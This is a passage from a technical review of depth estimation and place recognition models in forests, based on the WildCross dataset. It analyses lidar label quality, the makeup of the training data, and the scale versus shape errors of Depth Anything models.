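These weaknesses limit some conclusions more than others. A lidar measures distance directly, so faulty labels are an unlikely explanation when a model places a whole forest at twice its true distance. But label errors around leaves and the edges of trunks affect some pixels and not their neighbours, so they would look like shape errors in the model. They could therefore make the missing-information explanation look stronger than it is.

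Large random errors probably affect no more than about a fifth of the labelled pixels. On walks it did not train on, the best fine-tuned depth model predicts depth within a factor of 1.25 of the label for about 79% of pixels (a δ1 of about 0.79), and it could rarely do this where the labels had such errors. This estimate does not cover systematic errors, because a model can learn those during fine-tuning.

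### A newer filter for vegetation

*Visibility-Aware Reference Generation for Benchmarking Visual 3D Reconstruction in Vegetation-Rich Environments* (Zhong, Coombes and Liu, 2026) addresses the same problem and measures the error. Its tests used an earlier version of hidden-point removal, with a scale factor instead of an exponent. No single setting worked throughout the scenes, and one that was acceptable at close range could leave many background points in place at long range. The power function in WildCross avoids the dependence on overall size, but a single exponent would still have to suit both densely measured bark and sparsely measured foliage.

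Their solution starts with a visibility score for each projected point. The method sorts the depths of the neighbouring points in the image and looks for large gaps. The score is

σ = 1 − r,

where r is the share of neighbours on the near side of a gap in front of the point. Suppose a point at 10 m has ten neighbours, six at about 2 m and four at about 10 m. Then r = 0.6 and σ = 0.4, which suggests that the point is behind a surface at 2 m. The method tries a range of scale factors for each image and chooses the one that leaves about 5% of the pixels with a score below 0.7. It then removes those pixels too. This must also cost some correct labels, since a visible piece of background right beside a trunk has many nearer neighbours as well.

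Zhong and colleagues knew of no real dataset with both lidar scans and true depth, so they tested the method on simulated scenes, where the true depth is known. They projected the lidar points into the image of a camera slightly to one side of the lidar, because this offset is one reason points hidden from the camera appear in its image.

| Reference depth in simulation | AbsRel | Within 3% of true depth | Pixels with a depth |
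|---|---|---|---|
| Merged scans, no filter | 0.402 | 64% | 25% |
| Surface fitted to the points (Poisson reconstruction) | 0.139 | 73% | 6% |
| Hidden-point removal with automatic scale | 0.155 | 69% | 18% |
| The same, plus removal of low scores | 0.140 | 70% | 17% |

The full method is about as accurate as the fitted surface and keeps almost three times as many pixels. But the remaining errors are large. If 70% of the pixels are within 3% of the true depth and the average error is 14%, the other 30% must be off by nearly 40% or more on average. Zhong and colleagues found these errors mainly at the edges of objects. Even a single scan from the camera's position had an average error of 11%, because a laser point and a pixel near an edge can fall on different surfaces.

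Zhong and colleagues did not test the WildCross labels, or hidden-point removal at one fixed setting, so it is unclear how far these numbers apply to WildCross. WildCross also uses a different lidar and merges the scans from a whole walk, while they merged 21 scans. If its labels had a similar average error, that error would be nearly as large as the AbsRel of 0.16 that the best fine-tuned model scores against them, and small differences between good models would mean little. Zhong and colleagues say they know of no earlier work that used lidar as the reference for depth in this kind of environment, which overlooks WildCross.

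They then applied the method to BotanicGarden, a set of camera and lidar recordings from a botanical garden, where they also kept points that agreed with a depth model's prediction to within 3 cm. This makes the reference slightly circular, because they used it to test the same family of models. The effect is probably small, as the extra step added only about 2% more pixels in simulation. The method also assumes a static scene, so it does not solve the problem of moving leaves.

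### What the data splits test

WildCross uses four splits for visual and cross-modal place recognition. Each split holds out two walks with the same number, such as V-01 and K-01, for testing and trains on the other six, so every walk is used for testing once. Depth estimation has a single split, with V-01 and K-01 for testing, K-02 for validation and the other five walks for training.

In every split, the training and test walks come from the same two forests. In the depth split, for example, the training data include V-02, which covers the test route of V-01 in the opposite direction on the same day, and V-04, which repeats it in the same direction 14 months later. A fine-tuned model has therefore seen many of the test trees before. The same is true in place recognition when a query from a held-out walk is matched against the other walks, because the model trained on images from those walks.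 These splits are a fair test for a robot that returns to a forest where its model was trained, but not for one that enters a new forest.

The earlier datasets separated training and test data by location. *Wild-Places* held out whole regions of each forest, with a margin around them, and *WildScenes* kept at least 45 m between training and test samples. Knights and colleagues abandoned the *Wild-Places* split because they found it poorly suited to training large image networks.

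A stricter test would be to train a model in one forest and test it in the other. Vidanapathirana and colleagues did this for labelling image regions, scoring the overlap between predicted and hand-drawn regions, averaged over 12 classes. A model trained and tested in different parts of Karawatha scored 45.4, while a model trained in Venman scored 36.1 on the same test areas. The Venman model also had about 40% fewer training images, so the change of forest may not explain the whole drop. About 70% of the drop comes from two classes, structures and miscellaneous objects. The score for structures fell from 52.4 to 0.1, while the score for trunks fell only from 60.2 to 57.6 and for foliage from 86.8 to 85.2.

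The vegetation in the two forests therefore looks much alike to such a model, so even training on one forest and testing on the other would give little evidence of how it performs in spruce forest or rainforest. Vidanapathirana and colleagues expect a larger drop in performance in another country. The 14 months of recordings also include no bare branches or snow, because eucalypts keep their leaves in winter and Brisbane has no snow. *ForestLPR* (2025), a lidar place recognition method, describes the forest in these recordings as tall and dense with few low bushes. Its evaluation comes closer to testing transfer, because it trains on *Wild-Places* and then tests without fine-tuning on forest scans from a four-legged robot and on BotanicGarden.

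### Coverage compared with other datasets

| Dataset | Setting | Distance | Sensors used | Repeat visits | Depth labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Streets | 44 km | Camera and lidar | Within a drive | Yes, but not in the top part of the image |
| RELLIS-3D | Unpaved trails around a campus | 1.5 km | Camera and lidar | No loops within a recording | No |
| BotanicGarden | One botanical garden | 17 km | Camera and lidar | Yes, but with little change over time | Only those added by Zhong and colleagues |
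| Nordland | A railway line, filmed from a train | About 3,000 km | Camera | Same direction, four seasons | No |
| WildCross | Two forests | 33 km | Camera and lidar | Both directions, up to 14 months apart | Yes, over the full image height |

Among these datasets, only WildCross combines natural scenery, reverse visits and measured depth, which is why so much of the evidence depends on it. Nordland has stronger seasonal change, but its train always follows the same track in the same direction. WildCross's depth labels also cover more of the image's height than KITTI's, which affects comparisons of depth scores. KITTI's lidar does not reach the top of the image, so its scores leave out most of what is high above the road. WildCross scores include branches and tree crowns, where the labels are hardest to get right.

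## What the models were trained on

Knights and colleagues describe the models they tested on WildCross as pretrained on large, predominantly urban datasets. How well that description fits depends on the stage of training, and most current models go through two or three stages:

- Backbone pretraining, in which a network learns general features from unlabelled images.
- Task training, in which it learns to estimate depth, usually from a very large and varied collection.
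- Final tuning, which fixes the output a robot uses: distances in metres, or place descriptors.

Place recognition methods usually skip the middle stage and go straight from a pretrained backbone to training on labelled places.

### Backbones

*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) started with 1.2 billion web images and kept those that resembled images in existing research datasets. For each image in a dataset of more than a million, the researchers added a fixed number of the most similar web images. For smaller datasets, they sorted the web images into 100,000 clusters and drew 10,000 images from each cluster that contained more than three images from the dataset, keeping at most one million per dataset. For example, they found 3.7 million candidates using the 23,158 training images from KITTI and kept one million.

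They list every source of the resulting 142 million images, which makes it possible to add up the shares:

| Source | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs sorted by the object they show) and similar web images | 112.0 million | 78.8% |
| Landmarks and cities (Google Landmarks, Amsterdam, Oxford, Paris) | 11.7 million | 8.2% |
| Street scenes (Mapillary, KITTI, Cityscapes) | 3.4 million | 2.4% |
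| Other, including birds, flowers, food, cars and rooms | 15.0 million | 10.6% |

Only about one image in nine was included because it belongs to, or resembles images in, a collection of streets, cities or landmarks. The true share of urban scenes could be higher, since many ImageNet photographs have a street in the background, or lower, since some landmarks are waterfalls and mountains. The list has no figure for natural scenery. Birds and flowers account for 1.4% of the images, but a close-up of a flower contains little information about the layout of a trail. Oquab and colleagues also left out iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs, so that they could test the model on it.

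To train the successor model, *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) drew on public Instagram posts. They grouped the images into clusters at several levels, then sampled 1,689 million images from the clusters to cover all kinds of visual content evenly. They added a second set of images chosen for their similarity to existing datasets. The balanced sampling should keep forests represented alongside more popular subjects, but we cannot tell from it how many forest images there are or whether they resemble the view from a robot on a trail.

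This kind of pretraining deliberately includes street images, but they are a small share of the data. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a simplified version of the DINOv2 recipe with 161 million images. Its dataset again includes all of the Mapillary street sequences and Google Landmarks, which together make up about 2% of the total. The claim by Hall and colleagues that vision foundation models learned largely from urban scenes therefore doesn't fit DINOv2, and nothing published about DINOv3 supports it.

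### Depth models

Depth Anything V2, the model that Knights and colleagues tested, was trained on varied images in its middle stage and a very narrow set in its final stage. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Depth Anything V2*, first trained a large DINOv2-based teacher on 595,000 computer-generated images with exactly known depth. Only about 3% of these were street scenes from Virtual KITTI 2, and more than a quarter showed only interiors. The teacher then estimated depth for 62 million real photographs, and smaller student models learned from these estimates as if they were measurements (pseudo-ground truth). Driving videos supplied 13% of the photographs and Google Landmarks 7%. The rest came from a collection of interiors and five general photo collections.

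At this point the models produce only relative depth. To get depth in metres, Yang and colleagues tuned one version on Hypersim, a set of computer-generated interiors, and another on Virtual KITTI. Knights and colleagues say the version they tested was trained on both KITTI and Virtual KITTI, but Yang and colleagues and the Depth Anything team's model card list only Virtual KITTI for the released outdoor model. The confusion may come from a separate experiment in which Yang and colleagues tuned the model on real KITTI images. Either way, the outdoor model learned metric depth only from street scenes.

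The final stage uses Virtual KITTI 2, which has only 21,260 images according to Liu and colleagues, or one for every 2,900 photographs in the middle stage. The images repeat the same streets in different weather, so there are fewer distinct scenes than images. But they contain plenty of foliage. Yang and colleagues found that training on Virtual KITTI made depth maps sharper, which they attributed to fine structures such as leaves. A lack of leaves in the training data is therefore unlikely to explain failure in forests.

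The model card sets the maximum depth at 80 m for the outdoor version and 20 m for the indoor one, and recommends trying the indoor version first. Knights and colleagues report results only for the outdoor version, so it is unclear whether the indoor one would estimate the distance to a nearby trunk more accurately.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained several models on different data for *Depth Anything 3*. Their main model takes any number of images of a scene. About 84% of its training scenes are single computer-modelled objects, so it was not trained mainly on city images. Their metric model is closer to that description. They say they trained it on 14 datasets but name only 13: eight driving datasets, three indoor datasets and two of other outdoor scenes. None of the 13 is dedicated to forests. They do not say how many images each dataset contributed.

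This metric model also corrects for differences between cameras. Lin and colleagues multiply every training depth by 300/f, where f is the focal length in pixels. For example, a trunk 10 m away, photographed with a focal length of 600 pixels, gets the label 5. Users then multiply the model's output by f/300, using their own camera's focal length. A forest camera with a different focal length should therefore not, by itself, cause a scale error, although unfamiliar scenery still could.

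Driving data dominates because cars with lidar have recorded most of the measured outdoor depth. Liu and colleagues list seven purely outdoor datasets with depth from a laser sensor. Six are driving datasets, and the seventh, Make3D, has 534 images.

*MetricAnything* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has no separate street-only training stage. Its training data consist of about 20 million images with metric depth, from more than 10,000 camera models. During pretraining, the network receives an image and the depth at about 1% of its pixels, and has to predict the depth at the rest. A second model then learns from the first to predict depth from the image alone. Ma and colleagues classify the data by how the depth was obtained (reconstruction from several images, sensors or computer graphics), so the share of urban images is unclear.

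### Place recognition models

GSV-Cities consists of Google Street View images from many cities, and SF-XL covers only San Francisco. The Mapillary street sequences are more varied. *SelaVPR++* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes them as more than 1.6 million images from 30 cities, taken over seven years in urban, suburban and natural surroundings. Google Landmarks includes natural landmarks as well as buildings.

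Knights and colleagues do not say which of these collections each model they tested was trained on. The team that built GSV-Cities also developed MixVPR and BoQ, and GSV-Cities is the usual training set for both models and for SALAD. CosPlace comes from the team that built SF-XL and is trained on that collection. NetVLAD is older than all four collections, and its original versions were trained on Street View images of Pittsburgh and Tokyo. The more recent MegaLoc was trained on GSV-Cities, SF-XL and Mapillary, along with indoor scans and tourist photographs.

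AnyLoc is not trained for place recognition. However, its DINOv2 backbone learned from city images in Mapillary and Google Landmarks, without labels showing which images were of the same place.

The way developers label street images may matter as much as their content. Lu and colleagues trained on a combination of GSV-Cities, part of SF-XL, Mapillary and Pitts30k, a set of Street View images of Pittsburgh. For all but GSV-Cities, they adopted a rule from CosPlace that assigns each image to a category:

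category = (⌊east / M⌋, ⌊north / M⌋, ⌊heading / 60°⌋).

The brackets mean rounding down, and M is 10 or 15 m. Two images belong to the same place only if they fall in the same map square and the same 60° range of directions. If a camera faces 10° on one visit and 190° on the next, the last entry is 0 for the first image and 3 for the second, so training never treats them as the same place. The model therefore gets no examples of reverse revisits, and forest images labeled the same way would not supply any either.

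### Where "urban" is accurate

| Model | Stage | Data | Urban share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Backbone | 142 million web and dataset images | 2% from street sources, 8% from city and landmark sources |
| DINOv3 | Backbone | 1,689 million Instagram images, plus others | Not documented |
| Depth Anything V2 | Task training | 62 million photographs with estimated depth | 13% driving, 7% landmarks |
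| Depth Anything V2, outdoor | Final tuning | Virtual KITTI 2, about 21,000 images | All streets |
| Depth Anything 3, metric | Final tuning | 13 named datasets | 8 of 13 are driving datasets; share of images not documented |
| MetricAnything | Task training in metres | About 20 million images with depth | Not documented |
| NetVLAD | Place descriptors | Street View, Pittsburgh or Tokyo | All urban |
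| MixVPR, SALAD, BoQ | Place descriptors | GSV-Cities | Essentially all |
| CosPlace | Place descriptors | SF-XL | All San Francisco |
| MegaLoc | Place descriptors | Three street collections, indoor scans, tourist photographs | Mixed; share not documented |
| AnyLoc | No place training | DINOv2 features | As for DINOv2 |

Most of the models tested on WildCross were trained mainly on city images in the stage that determines their output. For their backbones and the middle stage of Depth Anything V2, most of the images came from general collections. The biggest gap in the record is how much natural scenery the training data contains, because even the developers who list their sources do not count forest images.

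### How a varied backbone can yield a city-bound system

A model's final stage can discard information that the backbone captured. For example, a backbone might produce two numbers for each image, one describing the outlines of buildings and one describing the pattern of bark. Building outlines are enough to tell places apart on city streets, so training may produce a descriptor that keeps the first number and gives the second a weight of zero. Two places in a forest might have the values (0.1, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.2). The backbone's outputs for them differ clearly, but both places get the descriptor 0.1, so a search that compares descriptors cannot tell them apart.

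Attention maps from Lu and colleagues show how training for place recognition changes what a model uses in an image. Plain DINOv2 features respond to passing riders, while the trained versions respond to buildings and trees. Ignoring riders is useful in a city, but a forest is nearly all trees, so the model has to tell one group of trees from another.

In depth estimation, the final stage of training determines how a model converts the layout of an image into metres. If a model has learned from street images that the middle of a typical scene is 40 m away, and in a forest it is 10 m away, the model could get every relative distance right and still place everything four times too far away. The 62 million photographs cannot prevent this, because their labels don't give distances in metres.

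Final tuning can also change the backbone. Yang and colleagues adjusted it when they tuned their metric models. Lin and colleagues did too, but at a tenth of the learning rate they used for the task-specific part. Lu and colleagues froze the backbone and trained small networks alongside it, partly because full fine-tuning can erase what a model learned earlier. Freezing preserves the backbone's features, but the trained part can still fail to use the ones that matter in a forest.

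### Isolating the final stage

Yang and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to isolating the effect of the training scenes. They trained the same DINOv2 backbone on one computer-generated dataset at a time and measured relative depth on images from elsewhere. The last four columns give δ1:

| Training data | Images | KITTI (streets) | NYU (indoor) | ETH3D (mixed) | DIODE (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
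| Virtual KITTI 2 (streets) | 20,000 | 0.896 | 0.842 | 0.714 | 0.867 |
| Hypersim (indoor) | 60,000 | 0.928 | 0.972 | 0.884 | 0.937 |
| TartanAir (mixed) | 306,000 | 0.913 | 0.963 | 0.820 | 0.929 |

The model trained on Virtual KITTI's street scenes did worst on every test, including the one on streets, so a mismatch between training and test scenes can't fully explain its weakness. The smaller number of training images may have contributed, but the model trained on TartanAir did worse on all four tests than the one trained on Hypersim, despite having five times as many images. Virtual KITTI seems to be poor training data for estimating depth in any setting.

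Real driving images had a similar limitation. When Yang and colleagues added 8.2 million of them to the training of a small model, δ1 on DIODE rose only from 0.926 to 0.927. Half as many landmark photographs raised it to 0.938. Even on the driving benchmark KITTI, the driving images helped less than general photographs from ImageNet (0.916 against 0.923). These results suggest that a more varied final training stage could help in forests even without forest images. But none of the tests used a forest, and all of them measured relative depth, not distance in metres.

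A full experiment would take one backbone already trained on the task and fine-tune one copy on street images and another on an equal amount of natural data. It would then test both copies on images from a city and a forest that were not in their training data. If the copy tuned on natural data did better in the forest and worse in the city, the scenery in the final training stage would explain the difference. If it did better in both, its data were more informative. If both copies did badly in the forest, the cause would lie in an earlier training stage or in the images themselves.

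The fine-tuning on WildCross differs from this in scale, since its depth split has about 299,000 training images, 14 times as many as Virtual KITTI 2. Its depth labels are also lidar measurements instead of exact computed values, and the test walks pass many of the trees seen in training. Keeping one image in 14, or about one per metre walked, would equalise the number of images. Researchers could also match the label quality by using MidAir, which Liu and colleagues list as 423,000 computer-generated images of varied terrain, although a drone's view differs from that of a robot on a trail.

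For place recognition, a fair comparison would need a similar number of separate sites as well as an equal number of images, because GSV-Cities covers many cities and WildCross only two forests. Both copies of the model would also have to be trained with the same rule for which images show the same place. Otherwise, a difference in how they handle places revisited from the opposite direction could come from the labels rather than the scenery.

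## Depth estimation in forests: wrong scale or wrong shape

The outdoor version of Depth Anything V2 learned distances in metres only from street scenes, so in a forest image it may get every distance wrong by the same factor. If that were its only error, multiplying all the distances in the image by one number would correct it. But if it also gets the relative distances of trunks, ground and background wrong, the model needs better training, or a robot using it needs a sensor that measures depth.

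### Scores before and after forest training

Knights and colleagues tested three sizes of this model on one held-out walk from each forest, V-01 and K-01, which together have about 101,000 images. They scored each model as released, then again after fine-tuning it on other walks through the same forests. Hall and colleagues later added the metric version of Depth Anything 3. They gave it the camera's focal length but did not fine-tune it.

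| Model | Forest training | δ1 | AbsRel | RMSE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2, small | No | 0.284 | 0.558 | 7.65 |
| Depth Anything V2, base | No | 0.222 | 0.769 | 7.92 |
| Depth Anything V2, large | No | 0.074 | 1.478 | 13.73 |
| Depth Anything 3, metric | No | 0.414 | 0.380 | 6.09 |
| Depth Anything V2, small | Yes | 0.746 | 0.172 | 3.41 |
| Depth Anything V2, base | Yes | 0.766 | 0.167 | 3.29 |
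| Depth Anything V2, large | Yes | 0.789 | 0.157 | 3.15 |

Without forest training, the large model gets only 7% of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the measured depth. Its average error (AbsRel) is 148%, so it must greatly overestimate some depths, because an underestimate can't be off by more than 100% of the true depth. If it overestimated every pixel by the same factor, that factor would be about 2.5, and a tree 8 m away would appear to be 20 m away. The small model's error of 56% could come from overestimates, underestimates or both.

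These low scores are weak evidence about forests, because the model does badly almost everywhere. *DepthEvidence* (2026), which proposes its own depth model, tested the outdoor version of Depth Anything V2 on nine other indoor and outdoor datasets. Its δ1 averaged 0.13 and was above 0.2 on only one of them. The indoor version averaged 0.30, which is another reason to try it in a forest. Even a change of road can cause failure. *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (2025), a dataset of highway, rural and urban driving, reports that models with nearly perfect scores on KITTI did far worse on its roads.

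Depth Anything 3 is a better indicator of how hard forests are because it works well elsewhere. It averaged 0.77 in the *DepthEvidence* tests but only 0.41 on WildCross.

Training on forest images greatly reduces the errors, but scores remain lower than on street images. The best fine-tuned model scores 0.789 on WildCross, while MoGe-3 scores 0.926 on KITTI without training on it. The comparison somewhat favors MoGe-3, because only the WildCross score includes the upper part of the image, where branches and tree crowns appear.

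### What a fit to lidar leaves uncorrected

Hall and colleagues also corrected several models' depth maps with the lidar labels. They followed a procedure from Lin and colleagues, who choose a scale s and an offset t for each image so that

corrected depth = s × predicted depth + t, with s > 0,

has the smallest squared error. RANSAC again limits the influence of outlying pixels, and the offset lets the fit remove some shape error as well as the scale error.

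| Output | δ1 before and after | AbsRel before and after | RMSE before and after (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2, small | 0.284 → 0.522 | 0.558 → 0.364 | 7.65 → 6.76 |
| Depth Anything V2, large | 0.074 → 0.573 | 1.478 → 0.334 | 13.73 → 5.88 |
| Depth Anything 3, metric | 0.414 → 0.601 | 0.380 → 0.354 | 6.09 → 6.18 |

Even when the fit takes two numbers per image from the reference depths, 40 to 48% of pixels remain outside the tolerance. The small fine-tuned model scores 0.746 without lidar input. Forest training therefore seems to correct shape errors that the fit can't, and the images must contain enough information to correct them.

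The result for Depth Anything 3 supports the same conclusion. Its δ1 rose, but so did its RMSE. An ordinary least-squares fit to all the scored pixels can't increase RMSE, because leaving the map unchanged (s = 1, t = 0) is an option. The RANSAC fit must therefore have made some pixels less accurate while improving others. This would happen if trunks, ground and background needed different corrections, or if some of the labels were wrong.

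Hall and colleagues do not say which walks they used to score the corrected maps. They needed corrected maps for training, so the scores before and after correction may come from different images.

Hall and colleagues also do not say whether they corrected the relative or the metric version of Depth Anything V2. *Depth Anything in 360°* (2025), which adapts the model to panoramas, fits the relative version's output to the inverse of the true depth and the metric version's output to the depth itself. Hall and colleagues compare the corrected maps with the metric model's original scores, which suggests that they used the metric version.

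The choice of fit matters because the wrong kind can make a correct depth map look wrong. Suppose a relative model outputs 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 for trunks at 2, 5 and 10 m. These outputs are perfect, since 1/D = 0.5d + 0.05 gives all three distances. Inverting them before the fit gives 1.11, 3.33 and 10. The straight line that gets the nearest and farthest trunks right then has s = 0.9 and t = 1, and it places the middle trunk at 4 m instead of 5. The ratio is exactly 1.25, so that trunk fails the δ1 test. The effect can be large on real data. In *ReDepth Anything* (2025), which presents a method for refining depth maps, the same Depth Anything V2 model scored 0.568 and 0.818 on KITTI with two different alignments. The metric version of Depth Anything 3 outputs depth directly, so its score of 0.601 is the most reliable of the three.

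A fit that minimises squared error in metres also doesn't maximise δ1. An error of 0.6 m barely affects the fit, but it makes a trunk at 2 m fail the δ1 test. With another fit, more of the nearby pixels might pass.

A mismatch in how depth is defined could also add an apparent shape error. If the label files contain the distance along each pixel's ray, as the published definition implies, and the model predicts distance along the camera's axis, even a perfect prediction would be too small towards the sides. With a 95° view, it would fail the δ1 test on the outer 31% of the image's middle row. Multiplying the prediction by about 1.2 would bring the whole row within tolerance, so this mismatch alone would not leave 40% of the pixels wrong. Fine-tuned models would also learn to compensate for the mismatch, which would add to their advantage.

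### Why the largest model does worst without forest training

Fine-tuning on forest data reverses the ranking of the three model sizes, moving the large model from worst to best. Knights and colleagues report this reversal but do not explain it.

The corrected maps suggest an explanation. After the fit to lidar, the large model scores 0.573 and the small one 0.522, so the large model's shapes are slightly better and its extra error must be mostly in scale and offset. Training on forest data corrects the distances, and the better shapes then improve the large model's results. This assumes that Hall and colleagues corrected the same metric models that Knights and colleagues tested.

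It does not explain why the large model's scale is worse. The larger network may have learned the typical distances in the street scenes more precisely and may apply them more rigidly in a forest. Computing the best scale factor for every image would test this. If the large model's factor were nearly constant, a single correction for the whole forest would remove much of its disadvantage. Some of the difference may also be chance, because only one model of each size has been released.

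Such reversals are uncommon in everyday scenes. Jiang and colleagues made 16 comparisons between adjacent sizes in five other model families. The larger model predicted shapes better every time, and in 14 comparisons it also had a higher δ1 before any correction. In the other two, δ1 fell although the shapes improved, as in the forest. Jiang and colleagues left out the metric version of Depth Anything V2 because they required a single model for indoor and outdoor scenes.

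### Everyday scenes fail mostly on scale

Jiang and colleagues found nearly the opposite outside forests. They ran eleven models on 4,406 images from seven indoor and outdoor datasets. Seven of the models can work with or without the true focal length, so the team tested those both ways, for a total of 18 evaluations and 79,308 depth maps.

They found 15,085 failures (maps with a δ1 below 0.5), or 19% of the maps. After they rescaled each map by its median ratio of true to predicted depth, the failures divided as follows:

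- In 78.8% of the failures, at least 90% of the pixels were now within tolerance. Jiang and colleagues call the structure of these maps intact.
- Another 19.5% were no longer failures, but more than 10% of their pixels were still wrong.
- The remaining 1.7% still failed.

The first two groups make up the 98.3% of failures that disappear after ideal scale correction. The correction is ideal because it uses all the true depths in the image, which a robot does not have.

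To check that the result did not depend on these thresholds, they also split the error in another way. Let dᵢ = ln pᵢ − ln gᵢ be the error of pixel i on a logarithmic scale, and let μ be the average of these errors over the image. Then

average of dᵢ² = μ² + average of (dᵢ − μ)².

Multiplying every predicted depth by the same factor can remove the first term but not the second. If a model predicts 6, 15 and 30 m for points at 4, 10 and 20 m, every dᵢ equals ln 1.5 and the second term is zero. If it predicts 4, 4 and 20 m for the same points, the first term is a third of the total error, even though no single factor can bring all three predictions within tolerance. Across the failed maps, the first term made up 93% of the error.

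The share of failures with intact structure varied by model and dataset. It was only 17% for DepthVLM, a vision-language model. It was 52% on DDAD, a driving dataset, and 77 to 95% on the other six datasets, so shape errors also occur outside forests.

### Comparing everyday scenes with the forest

The 98.3% from everyday scenes is a share of failed images, and an image stops counting as failed once half its pixels are right. The 0.52 to 0.60 from the forest is instead a range of average δ1 scores after correction. An image with an average forest score would pass the half-pixel test but fall far below the 0.9 required for intact structure. If every image counts equally in the average, an average of 0.601 means that at most 67% of the forest images (0.601 / 0.9) could reach 0.9, even if the rest scored 0. At least 33% would therefore have flawed shapes after this correction.

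Depth Anything 3 allows a closer comparison, because both groups tested its metric version with the focal length supplied.

| Depth Anything 3, metric | Jiang and colleagues, everyday scenes | Hall and colleagues, WildCross |
|---|---|---|
| δ1 before correction | 0.865 | 0.414 |
| δ1 after correction | 0.962 | 0.601 |
| Share of missing δ1 that the correction recovers | 72% | 32% |
| AbsRel before correction | 0.128 | 0.380 |
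| AbsRel after correction | 0.058 | 0.354 |

The two corrections differ, but the difference doesn't obviously explain the gap. Hall and colleagues fitted an offset as well as a scale, which should remove more error than a scale alone. However, their fit minimises squared error in metres, while the median ratio treats near and far pixels alike. Jiang and colleagues compared five ways of choosing the scale factor. The share of failures with intact structure stayed between 78.3% and 81.5%, so the choice hardly matters for most everyday images. But it matters a great deal when a few pixels are extremely wrong. In one image, where a model had placed 0.1% of the pixels at 1,000 m, δ1 after correction ranged from 0.77 to 0 across the methods. None of the five methods was RANSAC with an offset, so the comparison can't show how much the forest result depends on the fit.

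Errors in the forest labels also raise the models' measured error. Large random label errors probably affect at most about a fifth of the pixels, so they can explain only about half of the 40% of pixels that Depth Anything 3 still gets wrong after correction. Even allowing for wrong labels and an imperfect fit, shape errors are probably much more common in these forests than in the everyday scenes. The idea that pretrained models get the shape right and need only a new scale is well supported for everyday scenes but not for these forests.

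### Sharper labels from other models

Knights and colleagues show examples in which the model fine-tuned on lidar labels gets the overall distances right but blurs leaves and other fine detail that the released model showed sharply. Hall and colleagues attribute the blurring to the semi-dense labels, citing earlier reports that models lose detail when they train on incomplete depth maps.

Gaps in the labels may cause blurring because unlabeled pixels contribute nothing to training. Inconsistent labels could have a similar effect. If pixels along leaf edges are labeled 3 m (the leaf) and 6 m (the trunk behind it) equally often, and the model can't distinguish the two cases, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 4.5 m. There is nothing at that distance, and the prediction fails the δ1 test against both labels.

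Lin and colleagues had already encountered the problem when they trained Depth Anything 3. They used a second model, trained on computer-generated images, to produce a complete, sharp depth map for each photograph, then fitted that map to the measured depths. They trained the metric model on these maps most of the time and on the original measured depths only 20% of the time.

Hall and colleagues tried a similar approach on WildCross. They fine-tuned the small Depth Anything V2 model on five kinds of pseudo-ground truth.

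| Training labels | δ1 of the labels against lidar | δ1 of the fine-tuned model | RMSE of the fine-tuned model (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | – | 0.284 | 7.65 |
| Depth Anything 3, uncorrected | 0.414 | 0.413 | 5.87 |
| Depth Anything V2 small, fitted to lidar | 0.522 | 0.457 | 6.60 |
| Depth Anything V2 large, fitted to lidar | 0.573 | 0.505 | 5.73 |
| Depth Anything 3, fitted to lidar | 0.601 | 0.556 | 5.49 |
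| Prior Depth Anything | 0.980 | 0.728 | 3.52 |
| Lidar labels | – | 0.746 | 3.41 |

The table also gives the best available estimate of how much scale and shape each contribute. One set of labels consists of the small model's own outputs, fitted to lidar with a scale and an offset for each image, so the shapes still come from the model. Training on these labels raised δ1 from 0.284 to 0.457, while training on full lidar labels raised it to 0.746. About 37% of the total improvement therefore came from learning the right scale and offset, and the rest needed measured depths throughout the image. This comparison is cleaner than the lidar fit by itself because it uses the same model, the same forests and no lidar during the test, but it still depends on how well Hall and colleagues fitted the outputs.

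The fine-tuned model also kept most of the improvement from the fit. It scored 0.457, compared with 0.522 for its labels, even though it had to estimate scale from the image alone. These forest images must therefore contain usable cues to overall distance, at least for a model trained on images from the same forests.

Training on even uncorrected Depth Anything 3 outputs improved the small model's score from 0.284 to 0.413. This requires only forest images and a known focal length, so it could help where nobody has collected lidar. But a model trained this way is unlikely to do much better than its teacher.

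### How Prior Depth Anything uses lidar

*Depth Anything with Any Prior* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Prior Depth Anything, a method that combines an image with incomplete depth measurements in two steps. To fill in each pixel without a measurement, the method first finds the nearest measured pixels and chooses a scale and an offset that fit the relative depth map to those measurements, giving closer ones more weight. A second network then takes the image, the filled map and the relative depth map, and corrects remaining errors, such as those from faulty measurements.

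Each gap can therefore have its own scale and offset. If a model places one trunk at half its true distance and its neighbour correctly, no single factor can correct both, but separate local fits can. The improvement from 0.46–0.56 with single fits to 0.73 with local fits is further evidence that different parts of a forest image need different corrections.

The 0.980 agreement with lidar is weak evidence of accuracy because Hall and colleagues scored the output against the same lidar depths the method received as input. The method starts by copying those depths into the filled map. The second network can then change them, which explains why the agreement isn't perfect. A fair test would withhold some of the lidar points and score the method only on those.

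Tests with sparser measurements are more informative, and the method does well in them on other kinds of scenes. When Wang and colleagues gave it only eight lines of lidar points per image, its average error on KITTI was 4.7% of the true depth, compared with 8.9% for the large Depth Anything V2 model with the same measurements. On DIODE, the errors were 3.8% and 12.6%. None of their seven test datasets is dedicated to forests.

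In the forest, the model trained on these labels scores 0.728, which is a fairer measure because the model receives no lidar during the test. This is slightly below the 0.746 from training directly on lidar labels, but the example images show much sharper leaves. Hall and colleagues consider this the best compromise of the methods they tried. But they did not measure sharpness, and the depth scores ignore every pixel without a lidar label, including many on thin leaves and twigs. The example images also don't show whether the sharp leaves are at the right distance.

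### Missing cues between the trunks

Hall and colleagues attribute the remaining difficulty to large jumps in depth between trees, with few visual cues to mark them, but they did not test this directly. Fine-tuning improves results enough that the best model gets 79% of pixels right from the image alone, which limits how much missing cues can explain. They could account for some of the other 21%, along with label errors and insufficient training.

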